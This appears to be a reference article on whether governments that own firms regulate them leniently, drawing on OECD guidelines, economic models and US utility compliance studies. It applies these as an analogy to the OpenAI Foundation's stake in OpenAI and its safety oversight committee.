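# Governments That Own the Firms They Regulate, as an Analogue for AI-Lab Foundations

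## Owning a firm and overseeing it

Many governments own companies that they also regulate. A state may wholly own a power company while one of its agencies inspects the company's reactors, or own a bank while its supervisors check that the bank can pay its debts. Economists and political scientists have long asked whether governments go easier on their own firms than on private ones. The question is now relevant to artificial intelligence too, because the OpenAI Foundation, a charity, owns about a quarter of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and oversees the company's safety decisions.

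State ownership is common, and it is growing among very large firms. *Professional and active SOE ownership* (2024), a report by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), found 126 state-owned enterprises (SOEs) among the world's 500 largest companies by revenue in 2023, up from 34 in 2000. Of the 126, 86 were Chinese. In the OECD's mostly rich member countries, the state's share of the stock market is small, but its holdings are concentrated in closely regulated industries. *The COVID‑19 crisis and state ownership in the economy*, also from the OECD, reports that in 2018 the government was the largest shareholder in at least one electricity or gas firm in 33 of 35 member countries. The same was true for rail in 32 of 34, finance in 28 of 35 and telecoms in 20 of 35.

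### Two jobs

A regulator sets rules for an industry, looks for breaches and punishes them. The rules may concern prices, safety, pollution or how much capital a bank must keep. A legislature often writes the main rules and leaves the detail to the regulator. The OECD describes the regulators of energy, water, transport and communications as both rule-setters and referees, who have to balance the interests of government, industry and the public.

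As an owner, a shareholder votes at meetings, receives information about the company, elects and removes directors, approves very large transactions, votes on dividends, and decides whether to keep or sell its shares. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Guidelines on Corporate Governance of State-Owned Enterprises* (2025), the leading international standard on the subject, lists the same rights for governments and advises them to use those rights to protect the state's holding and "optimise its value".

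A regulator who refuses a price rise, orders an expensive repair or shuts a plant for a month lowers the firm's value, at least for a while. Private owners would bear that loss themselves, but if the state owns the firm, the treasury bears it through a smaller dividend or a request for money. A government in this position is an owner-regulator, meaning a body that holds equity in a firm and also sets or enforces rules on it. The term also covers bodies other than governments, and it implies nothing about how they behave. An owner-regulator might be lenient with its firm, or it might use its power as a shareholder to get repairs done sooner than any inspector could.

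### Four arrangements

Governments that own and regulate the same firm organise the two jobs in different ways, and much of the evidence on leniency depends on those differences.

In the simplest arrangement, the same body owns a firm and regulates it. The Philippine Amusement and Gaming Corporation (PAGCOR) regulates gambling and runs its own casinos under the name Casino Filipino. *PAGCOR targets casino exit by 2027* (Ta-Asan, 2026) reports that the corporation aims to leave the casino business by the third or fourth quarter of 2027 and is seeking government approval to privatise its casinos. A 2011 statute on state corporations calls for a "clear separation" of functions, but according to BusinessWorld the overlaps have continued.

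Other governments assign ownership and oversight to separate agencies. In Sweden, a central department acts as shareholder for the state's companies, including the power company Vattenfall, while the Swedish Radiation Safety Authority inspects Vattenfall's nuclear reactors. Both bodies still answer to the same cabinet, though by different routes, and are funded from the same state budget.

In a third arrangement, one level of government regulates firms that another level owns. American cities own many of the country's water utilities, and the federal Environmental Protection Agency sets the drinking-water standards that those utilities must meet. The federal government receives no dividends from these utilities, but for political reasons it may still find a city harder to punish than a company. Researchers can therefore use this arrangement to study how regulators treat public bodies when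 the regulators have no money at stake.

Finally, a government may hand enforcement to a regulator that the law protects from ministers. France's nuclear safety authority has this status and polices the reactors of EDF, an electricity company that the French state owns outright. Such protections, which lawyers and political scientists call formal independence, include fixed terms of office, a separate budget and appointment by the legislature.

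Some regulators are more independent than others. The OECD scores regulators in its member countries from 0 to 6 on the legal safeguards for their independence, and the average across five utility sectors barely changed between 2018 (4.11) and 2023 (4.14). Independent panels help choose the leaders of 46% of these regulators. In communications, governments nominate the leaders of 59% of regulators with no such panel. The head of a regulator described as independent may therefore have been nominated by the same government that owns the firm.

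### The OECD guideline on separation

The standard advice is separation of functions, which means giving ownership, policy and regulation to different public bodies. Guideline III.A of the OECD's recommendation, as revised by ministers on 3 May 2024, calls for "a clear separation between the state's ownership function and other state functions" that may affect the market in which its firms operate, and singles out regulation and policy-making. The OECD's commentary explains that a state with all three roles is both a major player in the market and its arbitrator. It says governments should address perceived as well as real conflicts of interest, and should keep the shareholding body separate from any part of the state that is a main customer or supplier of the firm.

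A companion guideline, III.E, asks governments not to exempt the firms they own from laws or from enforcement when those firms do business. The mention of enforcement matters because, as the OECD observes, regulators who bring cases against state-controlled firms can run into friction inside the government, which does not happen in the same way with private defendants.

The guideline gives only limited support to an argument about safety. It is non-binding and records what member governments agreed was good practice, so it does not prove that owner-regulators are lenient. III.A is also meant chiefly to keep state firms from gaining an advantage over private rivals, and only indirectly to keep them from hurting people. Its reasoning still applies fairly easily to safety, since skipping a safety rule is one way to save money.

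The OECD surveys how governments organise their shareholdings, which is close to measuring whether they separate ownership from regulation. A single shareholding body makes it easier to keep ownership away from the ministry that regulates an industry. Where each ministry holds the firms in its own field, the energy ministry is likely to own the power company and write energy policy too. The OECD's *Ownership and Governance of State‑Owned Enterprises 2024* (2024) reports that 53% of jurisdictions have centralised or co-ordinated ownership, up from 41% in 2021, and 27% have dispersed ownership.

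The 53% is more generous than it looks. It stands for 29 of 55 jurisdictions, and the breakdown in the OECD chapter on ownership shows how mixed they are:

| How the state holds its firms | Jurisdictions (of 55) |
|---|---|
| One central body whose only role is ownership | 6 |
| One central portfolio for many firms, ministries for the rest | 11 |
| Ministries hold the shares, a central department co-ordinates | 12 |
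| Two ministries share ownership of each firm | 7 |
| Two central bodies, each with its own set of firms | 4 |
| Ministries hold the shares separately | 15 |

Only the first row, which includes Sweden, is close to the textbook model. In the third row, ministries still formally own the firms. Dispersed ownership has risen from 17% of jurisdictions in 2021, partly because the survey added new countries and partly because some governments moved away from the recommended practice.

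The numbers are higher for equal treatment. The OECD's *Ensuring a level playing field* (2024) lists 43 of 54 jurisdictions as giving state firms similar or equal regulatory treatment to private ones. Many also allow exceptions: 17 for natural monopolies and reserved markets, 11 for firms with public service duties and 14 for other reasons. The earlier OECD note, using 2018 data, named nine member countries, including France, Italy and Canada, that could do more to apply all the rules for private firms to all state firms in the same markets. It also warned that its figures describe laws on the books, and that a government can write equal rules but enforce them unequally. The same warning applies to most figures of this sort.

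### Leniency and the compliance gap

From here on, "leniency" means treating a firm more softly than a similar firm would be treated. It can occur at three stages. The government may write a weaker rule for its own firm or exempt it. Inspectors may look less hard for breaches. Or the regulator may find a breach but reduce the penalty, waive it or set a later deadline.

Competition law shows why it helps to look at each point separately. Of 45 jurisdictions in the OECD data, only Costa Rica exempts commercial state firms from competition law in some sectors. But the same chapter cites recent OECD work suggesting that state firms may get more favourable treatment when authorities review mergers or bring antitrust cases, which a study of statutes alone would miss.

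A compliance gap is a difference in how often public and private firms break a rule. It is a fact about the firms, but people often mistake it for evidence about the regulator, and they can err in either direction.

Suppose the same inspectors oversee 100 city-owned water plants and 100 private ones, and record breaches at 20 of the city plants and 12 of the private ones. This compliance gap of eight plants could arise without any leniency toward the cities. The city plants may be older, or short of money because voters dislike higher bills, and the inspectors may have fined all 32 offenders by the same scale.

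In a second scenario, 20 plants in each group break the rule. Inspectors catch all 20 private offenders but only ten of the city ones, because they rarely check city plants. The official record then shows city plants breaking the rule half as often. Anyone who reads that record as a measure of behaviour will praise the cities for their care, when the low number comes from lenient inspection.

Leniency may also cause a gap in compliance over time, because a manager who expects no fine has less reason to spend money on compliance. To show that it did, a researcher needs evidence of how the regulator treated similar firms after similar breaches and some idea of how many breaches went undetected, and few studies have both.

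### The OpenAI Foundation

OpenAI began as a nonprofit and later raised money through a commercial subsidiary that the nonprofit controlled. In October 2025 it turned that subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a company with shareholders and a stated public purpose alongside profit. The Attorneys General of California and Delaware, who oversee charities in their states, agreed not to object after OpenAI accepted 20 conditions. Much of the detail below comes from Not For Private Gain, a coalition that opposed the restructuring and has tracked it since. Its judgements are a critic's, but it quotes the agreements at length.

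After the restructuring, the Foundation held 26% of OpenAI's common equity, worth about $130 billion at the time, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025). It also received a warrant, which gives it the right to more shares if OpenAI's share value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. OpenAI has not disclosed how many shares the warrant covers. By September 2026 the stake was worth close to $200 billion, based on figures from Not For Private Gain (2026).

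The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors. It can also remove them, as can the shareholders by a two-thirds vote, though the other shareholders may not remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. The Foundation's appointment powers come from a special class of stock, Class N, and not from its 26% stake, so in principle its control over who sits on the board is separable from its financial interest. The company also needs the Foundation's written approval for certain steps, such as changing its mission or selling material assets.

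The Foundation's oversight role belongs to the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), a committee of its board. The SSC reviews how OpenAI develops and releases models, and it can require the company to reduce a risk, up to halting a release. It can do this even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. Its chair, Zico Kolter, a member of the Foundation's board, has testified that the committee twice formally asked for a delay. The limits of its authority are hard to determine because the contract behind its approval right is not public, and neither is a 2024 document that apparently sets out its earlier powers.

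When the company's directors decide safety and security issues, they must consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. They may not weigh shareholders' financial interests, a restriction with no obvious counterpart in an ordinary company. The Foundation is itself a large shareholder, so on paper the directors must ignore its financial interests too.

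Most of the people who apply the rule sit on both boards. Not For Private Gain found that, as of early September 2026, every member of the Foundation's board except Kolter also sat on the company's board. OpenAI had not yet named the second Foundation-only director that the conditions called for within a year of the restructuring. Directors who sit on both boards must take annual training on which duties come with each seat. Not For Private Gain argues that if these directors turn out to be loyal mainly to the company, the Foundation's power over appointments would mean nothing in practice.

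Of the four arrangements, PAGCOR looks most like the Foundation, because in both cases one body holds the stake and does the overseeing. The SSC separates these roles somewhat, since its chair cannot sit on the company's board, but it is still a committee of the Foundation. The Attorneys General are more independent. They can act if the Foundation's directors neglect their charitable duties, so they serve more as a check on the Foundation than as a second inspector of OpenAI's models.

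The comparison can hold even though the Foundation has only a minority stake. Under the OECD definition, a state can control a firm without owning most of it, for instance through the power to appoint a majority of the board. If a government held the Foundation's rights, OpenAI would very likely count as a state-owned enterprise. But the OECD addresses its guidelines to governments, and its definition does not cover private charities. Treating AI-lab foundations, meaning nonprofits with a safety or charitable mission and equity in an AI developer, like state owners is therefore an analogy, and governments differ from foundations in ways that could make it fail.

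A nonprofit attached to an AI lab need not have both equity and oversight. OpenAI's first restructuring plan, from December 2024, would have left its nonprofit with shares but no oversight role beyond that of a minority shareholder. The nonprofit would have had a financial interest in the company but no safety powers to use leniently. Anthropic did roughly the opposite in 2023 with its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees help choose the company's directors but have no financial stake in it. The OpenAI Foundation is an owner-regulator because it has both shares and the power to stop a release.

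## Why an owner might be lenient or strict

Much of the thinking on this subject goes back to *Can the Government Regulate Itself?* (1977), a short essay about American government agencies by the political scientist James Q. Wilson and Patricia Rachal. They asked what happens when a public purpose requires one agency to change how another behaves. They concluded that "large-scale public enterprise and widespread public regulation may be incompatible," and that people who want more regulation might therefore do better to leave day-to-day management in private hands.

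*Differentiating Regulation of Public and Private Institutions* (Koppell, 1998) groups the reasons under four headings. One is money. The government can threaten to stop paying private hospitals through Medicare and Medicaid, its health insurance programmes, but Congress funds the hospitals for military veterans separately, so the health department has no payments to withhold from them. Public bodies also have other duties they can cite against a rule. The Boston Housing Authority defended its very poor record on the housing code by pointing to its duty to keep rents low.

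The other two obstacles concern power. A regulator can sue a private contractor or end its contract, but it has no control over another agency's budget, staff or structure, and that agency can call on allies elsewhere in government. Wilson and Rachal also doubted that courts could settle such disputes, because most constitutional scholars thought the separation of powers forbade it. That doubt remained when the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) clashed with the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company. The Department of Justice asked the Supreme Court whether a court could hear a dispute between two agencies whose heads both serve at the President's pleasure.

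Koppell's main objection is that all of Wilson and Rachal's examples are public bodies. Private firms might be at least as hard to regulate. They lobby too, often with more money, and their regulators also have competing goals, as when the Federal Aviation Administration had to promote airlines and keep them safe. Koppell coded 16 published case studies, half about public bodies and half about private ones. Courts played an active part in four of the public cases and two of the private ones, the opposite of what Wilson and Rachal expected. Regulators also got along better with public bodies, but that could mean either that the public bodies obeyed willingly or that their regulators had become lenient. With so few cases, the exercise mostly shows that Wilson and Rachal didn't make the comparison central to their 1977 essay.

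### The political cost of punishment

The comparison comes from *When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2016), which also models why public and private bodies might differ. In the model, a private firm and a public agency make the same product under the same rules. Each decides whether to comply, and the regulator then decides whether to punish any breach.

A firm complies when it expects compliance to be less of a burden than a violation. The burden of compliance includes paying for equipment and staff, which Konisky and Teodoro assume cost the same for public and private firms, and the difficulty of raising the money. A private water company can pass the cost of a new filter on to its customers, or apply for a higher price through a fairly legalistic procedure. A city utility has to persuade politicians, who have to answer to voters about their water bills, so the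 same filter is politically harder for it to fund.

A violator's expected loss depends on the chance of a penalty, the size of the penalty, the odds of escaping it on appeal, and any damage to the business. A public body has less to lose than a private firm because its regulator is less likely to punish it and it is more likely to win an appeal to a court or legislature. It also has no share price to fall and often no competitor to take its customers. Since compliance costs the public body more, the model predicts that public bodies will break the rules more often.

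The regulator makes a similar calculation, penalising a breach when tolerating it would be worse. Tolerating a breach harms the policy, and Konisky and Teodoro treat that harm as the same for equal breaches. Penalising one takes work and causes friction, and someone may overturn the penalty, leaving the regulator with the breach despite its effort.

For example, suppose a regulator counts tolerating a breach as a loss of 10 units and imposing a penalty as a loss of 6. If the penalty fails on appeal, the regulator bears both losses. If penalties against private firms fail one time in five, the expected loss from punishing is 6 plus a fifth of 10, or 8. That is less than 10, so the regulator punishes. If penalties against public bodies fail half the time, the expected loss is 11, so it lets the breach go. The regulator dislikes both breaches equally, but it is lenient with the public body because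 the penalty is more likely to fail.

Regulators may also find it harder to penalize public bodies. They may depend on the agency's services or see its managers as fellow public servants. A fine on a city utility falls on the same public that the regulator is supposed to protect. The ultimate threat against a private firm is closure, which is rarely credible against a public body. Konisky and Teodoro note that the EPA could hardly put the US Navy out of business. So their second prediction is that regulators will impose severe penalties on public bodies less often. They tested both predictions on American power plants, hospitals and water utilities.

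Two of the model's assumptions limit what it can explain. The first is that the regulator knows about every breach, so the model leaves out leniency that takes the form of not looking for breaches. The second is that tolerating a breach does the same harm whoever commits it. A government might suffer more from a scandal at its own plant than at somebody else's. If that also made its regulators less tolerant, the prediction of lighter punishment would weaken.

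Konisky and Teodoro expect leniency even though nobody in their model earns a dividend, which is the model's most important feature for a comparison with shareholders. They attribute the leniency to the political costs of complying and of punishing, together with the public body's political prospects on appeal. If they are right, selling the government's shares would reduce leniency only to the extent that it also deprived the firm of political allies. Their theory also might not apply to a shareholder with no political tie to its firm.

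### Income from the firm

The money motive appears more plainly in a later article, Wilson and Richardson's *Public Ownership vs. Energy Conservation* (1985). *Public Ownership vs. Energy Conservation* compared three city-owned electricity companies with three private ones in California, Florida and Texas, at a time when officials wanted utilities to help customers use less power. The private companies did more to help. State commissions, which by then had skilled and ambitious staff, regulated them closely. The city companies answered to lay boards and city councils with almost no staff of their own, and an official at the Los Angeles utility told the interviewer that "we educate the board".

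The city companies also paid the cities that owned them. Los Angeles received $55.3 million from its utility in the 1983–84 fiscal year, and San Antonio an estimated $73 million in 1983. Wilson and Richardson argued that a council would watch price increases closely but care little about what else the utility did as long as the payments continued. Lower electricity sales could threaten those payments.

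This is closer to a shareholder's situation, but still quite different. The payments were a percentage of gross revenue, so an expensive repair would have reduced them only if it interrupted sales, whereas a shareholder would lose money either way. Officials were also promoting energy saving as a policy, and at least two of the three city utilities had spare generating capacity and little reason to discourage demand. The evidence, which came from interviews at six companies, makes the income motive plausible but does not show how strong it is.

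If income motivates leniency, it should grow with the size of the owner's stake and with the cost of the safety measure to the firm, and it should fade when the owner sells. If politics motivates it, even a regulator with no stake should be lenient toward public bodies, especially those with powerful allies.

### The case for a stricter owner

Economists have also given reasons to expect the opposite. They start from the result that ownership would not matter if a government could write a contract covering every eventuality. It could then get the same behaviour from a private firm as from its own by paying for what it wanted and penalising what it did not. Ownership therefore matters only when the contract leaves out something important.

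*Economic Rationales for the Scope of Privatization* (Shapiro and Willig, 1990) models a government that learns more about a firm's costs by owning it than by regulating it from outside. This information advantage would be considerable in safety. An inspector sees what the firm files and what turns up on visits, while an owner with its own directors on the board may hear about a cracked pipe before anyone has decided whether the law requires the firm to report it.

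In his *Comment on "Public Versus Regulated Private Enterprise," by Willig* (1994), Laffont doubted that public owners are better informed and wanted evidence for it. He pointed out that a public firm also has a manager, who has his own aims and controls what the government learns. France's Finance Ministry complained that it knew less about certain firms after the state nationalised them. The firms had needed to justify their subsidies to the ministry when they were private, but after nationalisation their well-connected directors could go straight to the president. This suggests that how much a public owner knows depends on who reports to whom. A listed private company also has a share price, which gives everyone some information about its condition.

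In Shapiro and Willig's model, better information also has a drawback, because the official in charge of the firm may have a private agenda. An official who runs a public firm can easily bend it to that agenda, while an outsider who knows little about a private firm's costs has trouble doing so. Public ownership therefore makes it easier for officials to pursue whatever they already want. An official who cares about safety can find the hazards and fix them, and one who cares about dividends or the next election can find places to save money. Laffont thought that democratic institutions could restrain such officials, and that the choice between public and private ownership was therefore more a matter of political science than of economics.

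An owner can also give orders. *The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) developed this point with prisons as its main example. A contract or rule cannot describe every way to run a prison safely. The prison's owner has "residual control rights", the right to decide whatever the contract leaves open. A private contractor who owns the prison can therefore hire cheaper guards without asking anyone, unless the contract forbids it, while the manager of a government-owned prison needs the government's permission.

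In the model, the manager puts effort e, measured in dollars, into cutting costs. This saves c(e) and reduces quality by an amount worth b(e) to the public. A private owner keeps the savings and does not bear the loss of quality, so he continues until the last dollar of effort saves one dollar, where c′(e) = 1. The best level of effort for society is lower, where the last dollar of effort saves one dollar after subtracting the value of the lost quality, so c′(e) − b′(e) = 1.

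Suppose, with invented figures, that a manager could put $1.5 million worth of effort into a staffing plan that saves $3 million but makes the prison $2 million worse for the public. A private contractor would go ahead because it would gain $1.5 million, even though society would lose $500,000. In a public prison, the manager would need the government's approval and would have to split with it the $1 million left after subtracting the harm to the public from the savings. He would receive at most $500,000, which is less than his effort is worth, so he would not pursue the plan.

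The same reasoning applies to regulation, since Hart and colleagues note that one can read any regulatory policy as an incomplete contract. This gives the strongest reason to expect an owner to be strict. A regulator with no ownership rights needs a rule that covers the danger, proof of a breach and a penalty that survives appeal, whereas an owner can tell the managers to replace a faulty valve and dismiss them if they refuse. This power matters most for new hazards that no rule covers yet. A public owner also doesn't have to maximise profit, so it can accept a smaller dividend in return for a safer plant, which private shareholders would be unlikely to welcome.

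In their 1993 book on the economics of regulation, Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole argued that the managers of a regulated private firm answer to both shareholders, who want profit, and a regulator, who wants something else. Each weakens the incentives that the other sets up. Government ownership removes this conflict, but managers who expect the state to redirect their investments to its own purposes will invest less. Hart and colleagues similarly find that a public manager has less reason than a private contractor to cut corners, but generally also less reason to look for improvements in quality. A publicly owned plant might therefore take fewer new risks but also be slower to adopt better safety equipment.

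Whether an owner uses its power over a firm depends on what it wants. The city councils that Wilson and Richardson studied could give orders to their utilities but seldom did so to promote energy saving. Hart and colleagues assume in their basic model that the official faithfully represents the public, then relax that assumption to allow for corruption and patronage.

### Splitting up the regulators

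If one overseer may have the wrong motives, a government can divide the job. *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (Laffont and Martimort, 1999) shows that splitting regulatory tasks among several bodies can protect against capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the firm it oversees. Each regulator in the model sees only part of the firm's affairs, so one that offers to keep quiet in return for a favour does not know what the other has learned. It therefore gets less from the deal than a single, better-informed regulator could.

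*The Public Management of Risk* (Hiriart, Martimort and Pouyet, 2010) applies the idea to safety. It distinguishes the inspector who visits before an accident from the investigator who comes afterwards. If one agency does both jobs, the firm can spread its favours over many occasions, and small favours are easier to arrange and hide than one large one. With separate agencies, an inspector who takes a bribe risks the investigator later discovering both the neglect and the payment. Separation makes capture easier to prevent, and in the model it leads to more investigations after accidents.

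Hiriart and colleagues give a Canadian example of something close to an owner-regulator. For many years the Department of Transport ran airports and air traffic control, set safety standards, licensed airlines and crews, and investigated air accidents, including ones in which its own services might have been at fault. Concern about its independence led the government to create a separate Canadian Aviation Safety Board. The US Department of Energy instead merged the office that issued safety guidance for its nuclear sites with the one that checked performance, and Hiriart and colleagues doubted that this was wise.

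These models concern bribes and favours, and none of their regulators owns shares. But a shareholding resembles a favour in that the owner gains when an expensive problem stays hidden, though no deal is needed. This gives some theoretical support to separating ownership from regulation, provided the two bodies really are separate, since a minister who directs both could undo the effect. Dividing authority can also make bribery worse. Hiriart and colleagues cite earlier work by Shleifer and Vishny in which several officials, each acting alone, demand more in bribes than a single official would.

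### A worked example

The following example, which is this reference's own illustration, puts the main considerations into one inequality. An overseer owns a share s of a firm and can order a safety measure, such as a shutdown or a delay. It acts when

wH + sλH > sL + k

H is the harm the measure would prevent, and w is the weight the overseer gives to that harm. λ is the part of the harm that the firm would have to pay for through compensation or fines, and L is what the measure costs the firm. The overseer bears its share of both amounts. k is the burden on the overseer of acting at all, including the political trouble.

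H is an average over possible outcomes, so a measure that lowers the chance of a $240 billion disaster by one percentage point counts as preventing $2.4 billion of harm. Suppose H is $2.4 billion, L is $10 billion, and the overseer gives the harm its full weight (w = 1) and faces no cost of acting (k = 0). The table compares the two sides of the inequality, in billions of dollars, for three sizes of stake.

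| Overseer's stake | Firm pays for none of the harm (λ = 0) | Firm pays for half (λ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4 against 0: acts | 2.4 against 0: acts |
| 26% | 2.4 against 2.6: does not act | 2.71 against 2.6: acts |
| 100% | 2.4 against 10: does not act | 3.6 against 10: does not act |

All three overseers care equally about the harm, so the difference in their decisions comes from their stakes alone and requires no corruption or neglect. With these figures, an overseer acts if its stake is below (wH − k) / (L − λH), which is 24% when the firm pays for none of the harm and about 27% when it pays for half. The example is deliberately a close call, since a stake of 26%, the size of the OpenAI Foundation's, falls between the two. A government that owns a whole firm is far above both thresholds.

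Liability is of limited help, especially with catastrophes. Even if the firm had to pay for all the harm, the threshold would rise only to 32%. A firm also cannot pay out more than it has. Hiriart and colleagues build this limit into their model and note that American law also caps what nuclear operators owe after an accident. A firm with $60 billion could cover at most a quarter of a $240 billion disaster, and the owner of 26% will act only if λ is above 0.32.

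A stake instead makes an overseer stricter when λH is greater than L, because the measure then saves the firm money. Suppose H is $24 billion, the firm would pay for half of it, and L is still $10 billion. The measure then leaves shareholders $2 billion better off. An overseer that cares nothing about the harm (w = 0) and faces $300 million of political trouble will not act if it has no stake. With a 26% stake it gains $520 million, so it acts. Where the firm itself would pay for most accidents and prevention is cheap, a financial interest can lead an overseer to act even if it lacks public spirit.

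The inequality also shows how the theories differ. Konisky and Teodoro's regulator has no stake, so s is zero, and their argument is mainly about k, the cost of acting. In the first example, a k of $2.5 billion would keep even the overseer with no shares from acting. The power to give orders lowers k, and better information may reveal an H that an outside inspector would have missed. The weight w represents motives. With λ at zero, an owner of 26% would still act if it counted the harm at 1.1 times its dollar value, while a full owner would have to count the harm at more than four times its dollar value.

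### Whether the firm's loss is society's loss

Ordering the measure, which the example has so far treated as the better choice, is too strict if the $10 billion is a real loss to society, such as electricity that nobody generates or medicines that arrive late. The measure then destroys $10 billion of value to prevent $2.4 billion of harm. An overseer with no stake ignores that cost and orders the measure anyway, while a full owner bears the whole loss and rightly decides against it.

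Hiriart and colleagues use the same test of efficiency. In their model, care is worthwhile only if it reduces the expected damage by at least as much as it costs. In Hart and colleagues' model, too, the inefficiency comes from leaving out someone's losses. The official considers everyone's welfare except the manager's, and Hart and colleagues observe that giving the manager's welfare equal weight would produce the best possible outcome.

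But a firm's loss can also be someone else's gain. If a shutdown sends customers to a rival with equally good products, much of the lost profit goes to the rival. If a measure ends an overcharge, the customers gain what the firm loses. Let f be the fraction of L that is a loss to society. The measure then benefits society when H is greater than fL, or when f is below 24% in the example. With w = 1 and both λ and k at zero, the overseer acts when H is greater than sL, so its decision matches society's interest when its stake s equals f. An overseer with no shares therefore decides correctly if the firm's loss is entirely a transfer to others, a full owner does if none of it is a transfer, and a 26% owner does if about a quarter of it is a loss to society.

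Nobody chooses a shareholding on that basis, and f would be very hard to measure. f also changes from one decision to the next, while the stake usually stays the same, and it can exceed 1 because a shutdown may hurt customers as well as the firm. If the firm is liable for the harm, a full owner that counts both the harm and the compensation its firm would pay is counting the same harm twice, and will sometimes be too strict.

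Regulators with no shares usually care more about costs than the inequality implies. Firms complain, politicians worry about jobs and prices, and the law may require the regulator to weigh costs against benefits. Part of L therefore affects even a regulator that owns nothing, some of it through k. Whether owning shares makes a regulator more lenient still, and by how much, has to be judged from how real owners and regulators have behaved.

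## Public and private utilities compared

Konisky and Teodoro's model predicts that public bodies break rules more often than private ones and that regulators punish them less severely. They tested this on American power plants, hospitals and water utilities, which suit the test because public and private owners do much the same work under the same rules. Their air-pollution data cover 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals under the Clean Air Act from 2000 to 2011. Their water data cover 4,277 utilities that each served at least 10,000 people, under the Safe Drinking Water Act from 2010 to 2013. Governments owned 11% of the power plants, 18% of the hospitals and 89% of the water utilities.

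### How the regressions isolate ownership

A simple count of violations could mislead. If cities happened to own more power plants in states with strict inspectors, public plants would have worse records for reasons unrelated to their owners. Konisky and Teodoro therefore used regression, a statistical method that estimates how violations vary with ownership while holding other measured differences constant. For power plants and hospitals, their model has roughly this form:

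log-odds of a violation = β × public + size and type of facility + last year's inspections, penalties and violations + county conditions + state effect + year effect

"Public" is 1 for a government-owned facility and 0 for a private one, so β measures the gap between them. The state effect absorbs whatever stays the same in a state over the period, such as a strict agency. The year effect absorbs whatever changes for everyone at once, such as a recession. County conditions include income, poverty, unemployment and racial make-up, since public hospitals may serve poorer areas. The water model instead uses the number of violations as its outcome, and controls for the water source, the number of people served, whether the utility buys its water from a wholesaler, and whether the system is newer.

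Including last year's violations makes the effect of ownership harder to detect, because last year's record already reflects some of it. Konisky and Teodoro found that their results held when they left those violations out. A more serious weakness is that the air model doesn't control for a plant's age or fuel. If cities tend to run older or dirtier plants than companies do, β includes that difference too.

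### Compliance

In an average year, about 11% of the power plants and hospitals were out of compliance with the Clean Air Act. About 5% were high-priority violators, facilities that fail, often persistently, to meet core duties such as pollution limits. Public facilities were about one percentage point more likely than otherwise similar private ones to fall into each category. Relative to the averages, that is an increase of 9% for noncompliance and 20% for high-priority violations.

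Public water utilities had 14% more health violations and 29% more monitoring violations than private ones. A health violation means the water exceeded a contaminant limit or the utility failed to use a required treatment. Monitoring violations are mostly missed tests and late reports. Konisky and Teodoro consider monitoring violations the better sign of an owner's influence, because a polluted river can cause a health violation at a well-run utility, while a missed test is usually the management's fault.

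The gaps between public and private water utilities are small in absolute terms, at about one extra health violation per public utility every 50 years and one extra monitoring violation every five or six years. The relative gaps are larger than the published percentages, which compare the gap with the average for all utilities. The model's coefficients imply that a public utility commits about 62% more health violations and 73% more monitoring violations than a private one with the same characteristics and recent record.

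All four differences are statistically significant, although the one for ordinary non-compliance with the Clean Air Act is only barely so. When Konisky and Teodoro included every type of facility that states must report to EPA under that law, public facilities still had somewhat worse records, but the difference was no longer significant. They attribute this to the variety of facilities in the larger group, which is plausible, since few private firms do the same work as a city incinerator. The air result therefore applies to power plants and hospitals, and may not hold for government-owned polluters in general.

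### Conflicting results on water

Wallsten and Kosec (2008) reached a different conclusion using EPA's drinking-water records. In *The effects of ownership and benchmark competition*, they studied every community water system in the country from 1997 to 2003 and found that ownership generally made no difference to compliance. They also found fewer violations where customers and regulators could compare a system with others nearby. Konisky and Teodoro counter that this analysis contains several differences between public and private systems, and that the two studies broadly agree after allowing for their different methods. In an earlier working paper, Kosec and Wallsten reported that their results reversed for systems serving more than 100,000 people, so an average across all sizes could hide gaps in opposite directions.

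The strongest result in favour of public ownership comes from *Can Private Water Companies Deliver Quality?*, which covers the same years as Konisky and Teodoro but 52,011 systems instead of 4,277. Private systems did worse than public ones on water quality and treatment, and especially on procedure. The gap depended on the size of the system, likely because large and small private systems have different kinds of owner. A private system serving more than 10,000 people is probably run by a professional water company, while the small ones include those of mobile-home parks and housing subdivisions.

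Fu, Liu and Swallow (2020), in *Effectiveness of Public versus Private Ownership*, studied a wider range of water systems, 317,587 in all, from 1988 to 2017, including campgrounds and petrol stations with their own supplies. Public systems had more health violations than private ones but fewer monitoring violations, both in the full sample and among community systems alone. Among systems serving more than 50,000 people, public systems also had more monitoring violations in one set of estimates, as in Konisky and Teodoro's sample of larger utilities. That difference was no longer significant once Fu and colleagues accounted for conditions in each municipality.

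Fu and colleagues suspect that some private operators skip a test when they expect to fail it, because a missing sample has milder consequences than a contaminated one. State agencies issued administrative orders for about 9% of contaminant violations but only 4% of monitoring violations. Fu and colleagues also found comments in EPA's records showing that many private systems had missed a sample and never sent it in. If they are right, private systems have a better health record partly because some operators skipped tests. Fu and colleagues decline to conclude that public water is less safe.

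Location also explains much of the gap. Public systems had more contaminant violations than private ones, but the difference shrank by about two-thirds once Fu and colleagues controlled for year and municipality. A poor town with bad groundwater may have a public system because no company wants to buy the system.

Studying systems that change owners avoids some of these problems. Sorensen Montoya (2024), in *Privatization and Quality*, followed municipal systems in four states before and after their sale to private companies and compared them with similar systems that stayed public. The sales led to 1.4 fewer violations, against an average of 1.17 in the sample, and to a 20% fall in an index of regulated contaminants. The second result matters because better paperwork alone could reduce recorded violations but would not make the water cleaner.

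This is the best evidence that private ownership can improve compliance, though the ownership itself may not be the cause. American cities often sell their systems when they cannot afford repairs, and the buyers tend to be larger companies with more experts. A city given the same money and advice might have done as well. Sorensen Montoya also found that private systems charge more. Konisky also warned in Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* that privatisation can reduce accountability and lead to overspending on infrastructure.

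| Study | Systems covered | Health standards | Monitoring and reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wallsten and Kosec | All community systems, 1997–2003 | Little difference overall | Little difference overall |
| Konisky and Teodoro | 4,277 larger utilities, 2010–2013 | Public worse | Public worse |
| *Can Private Water Companies Deliver Quality?* | 52,011 systems, 2010–2013 | Private worse | Private much worse |
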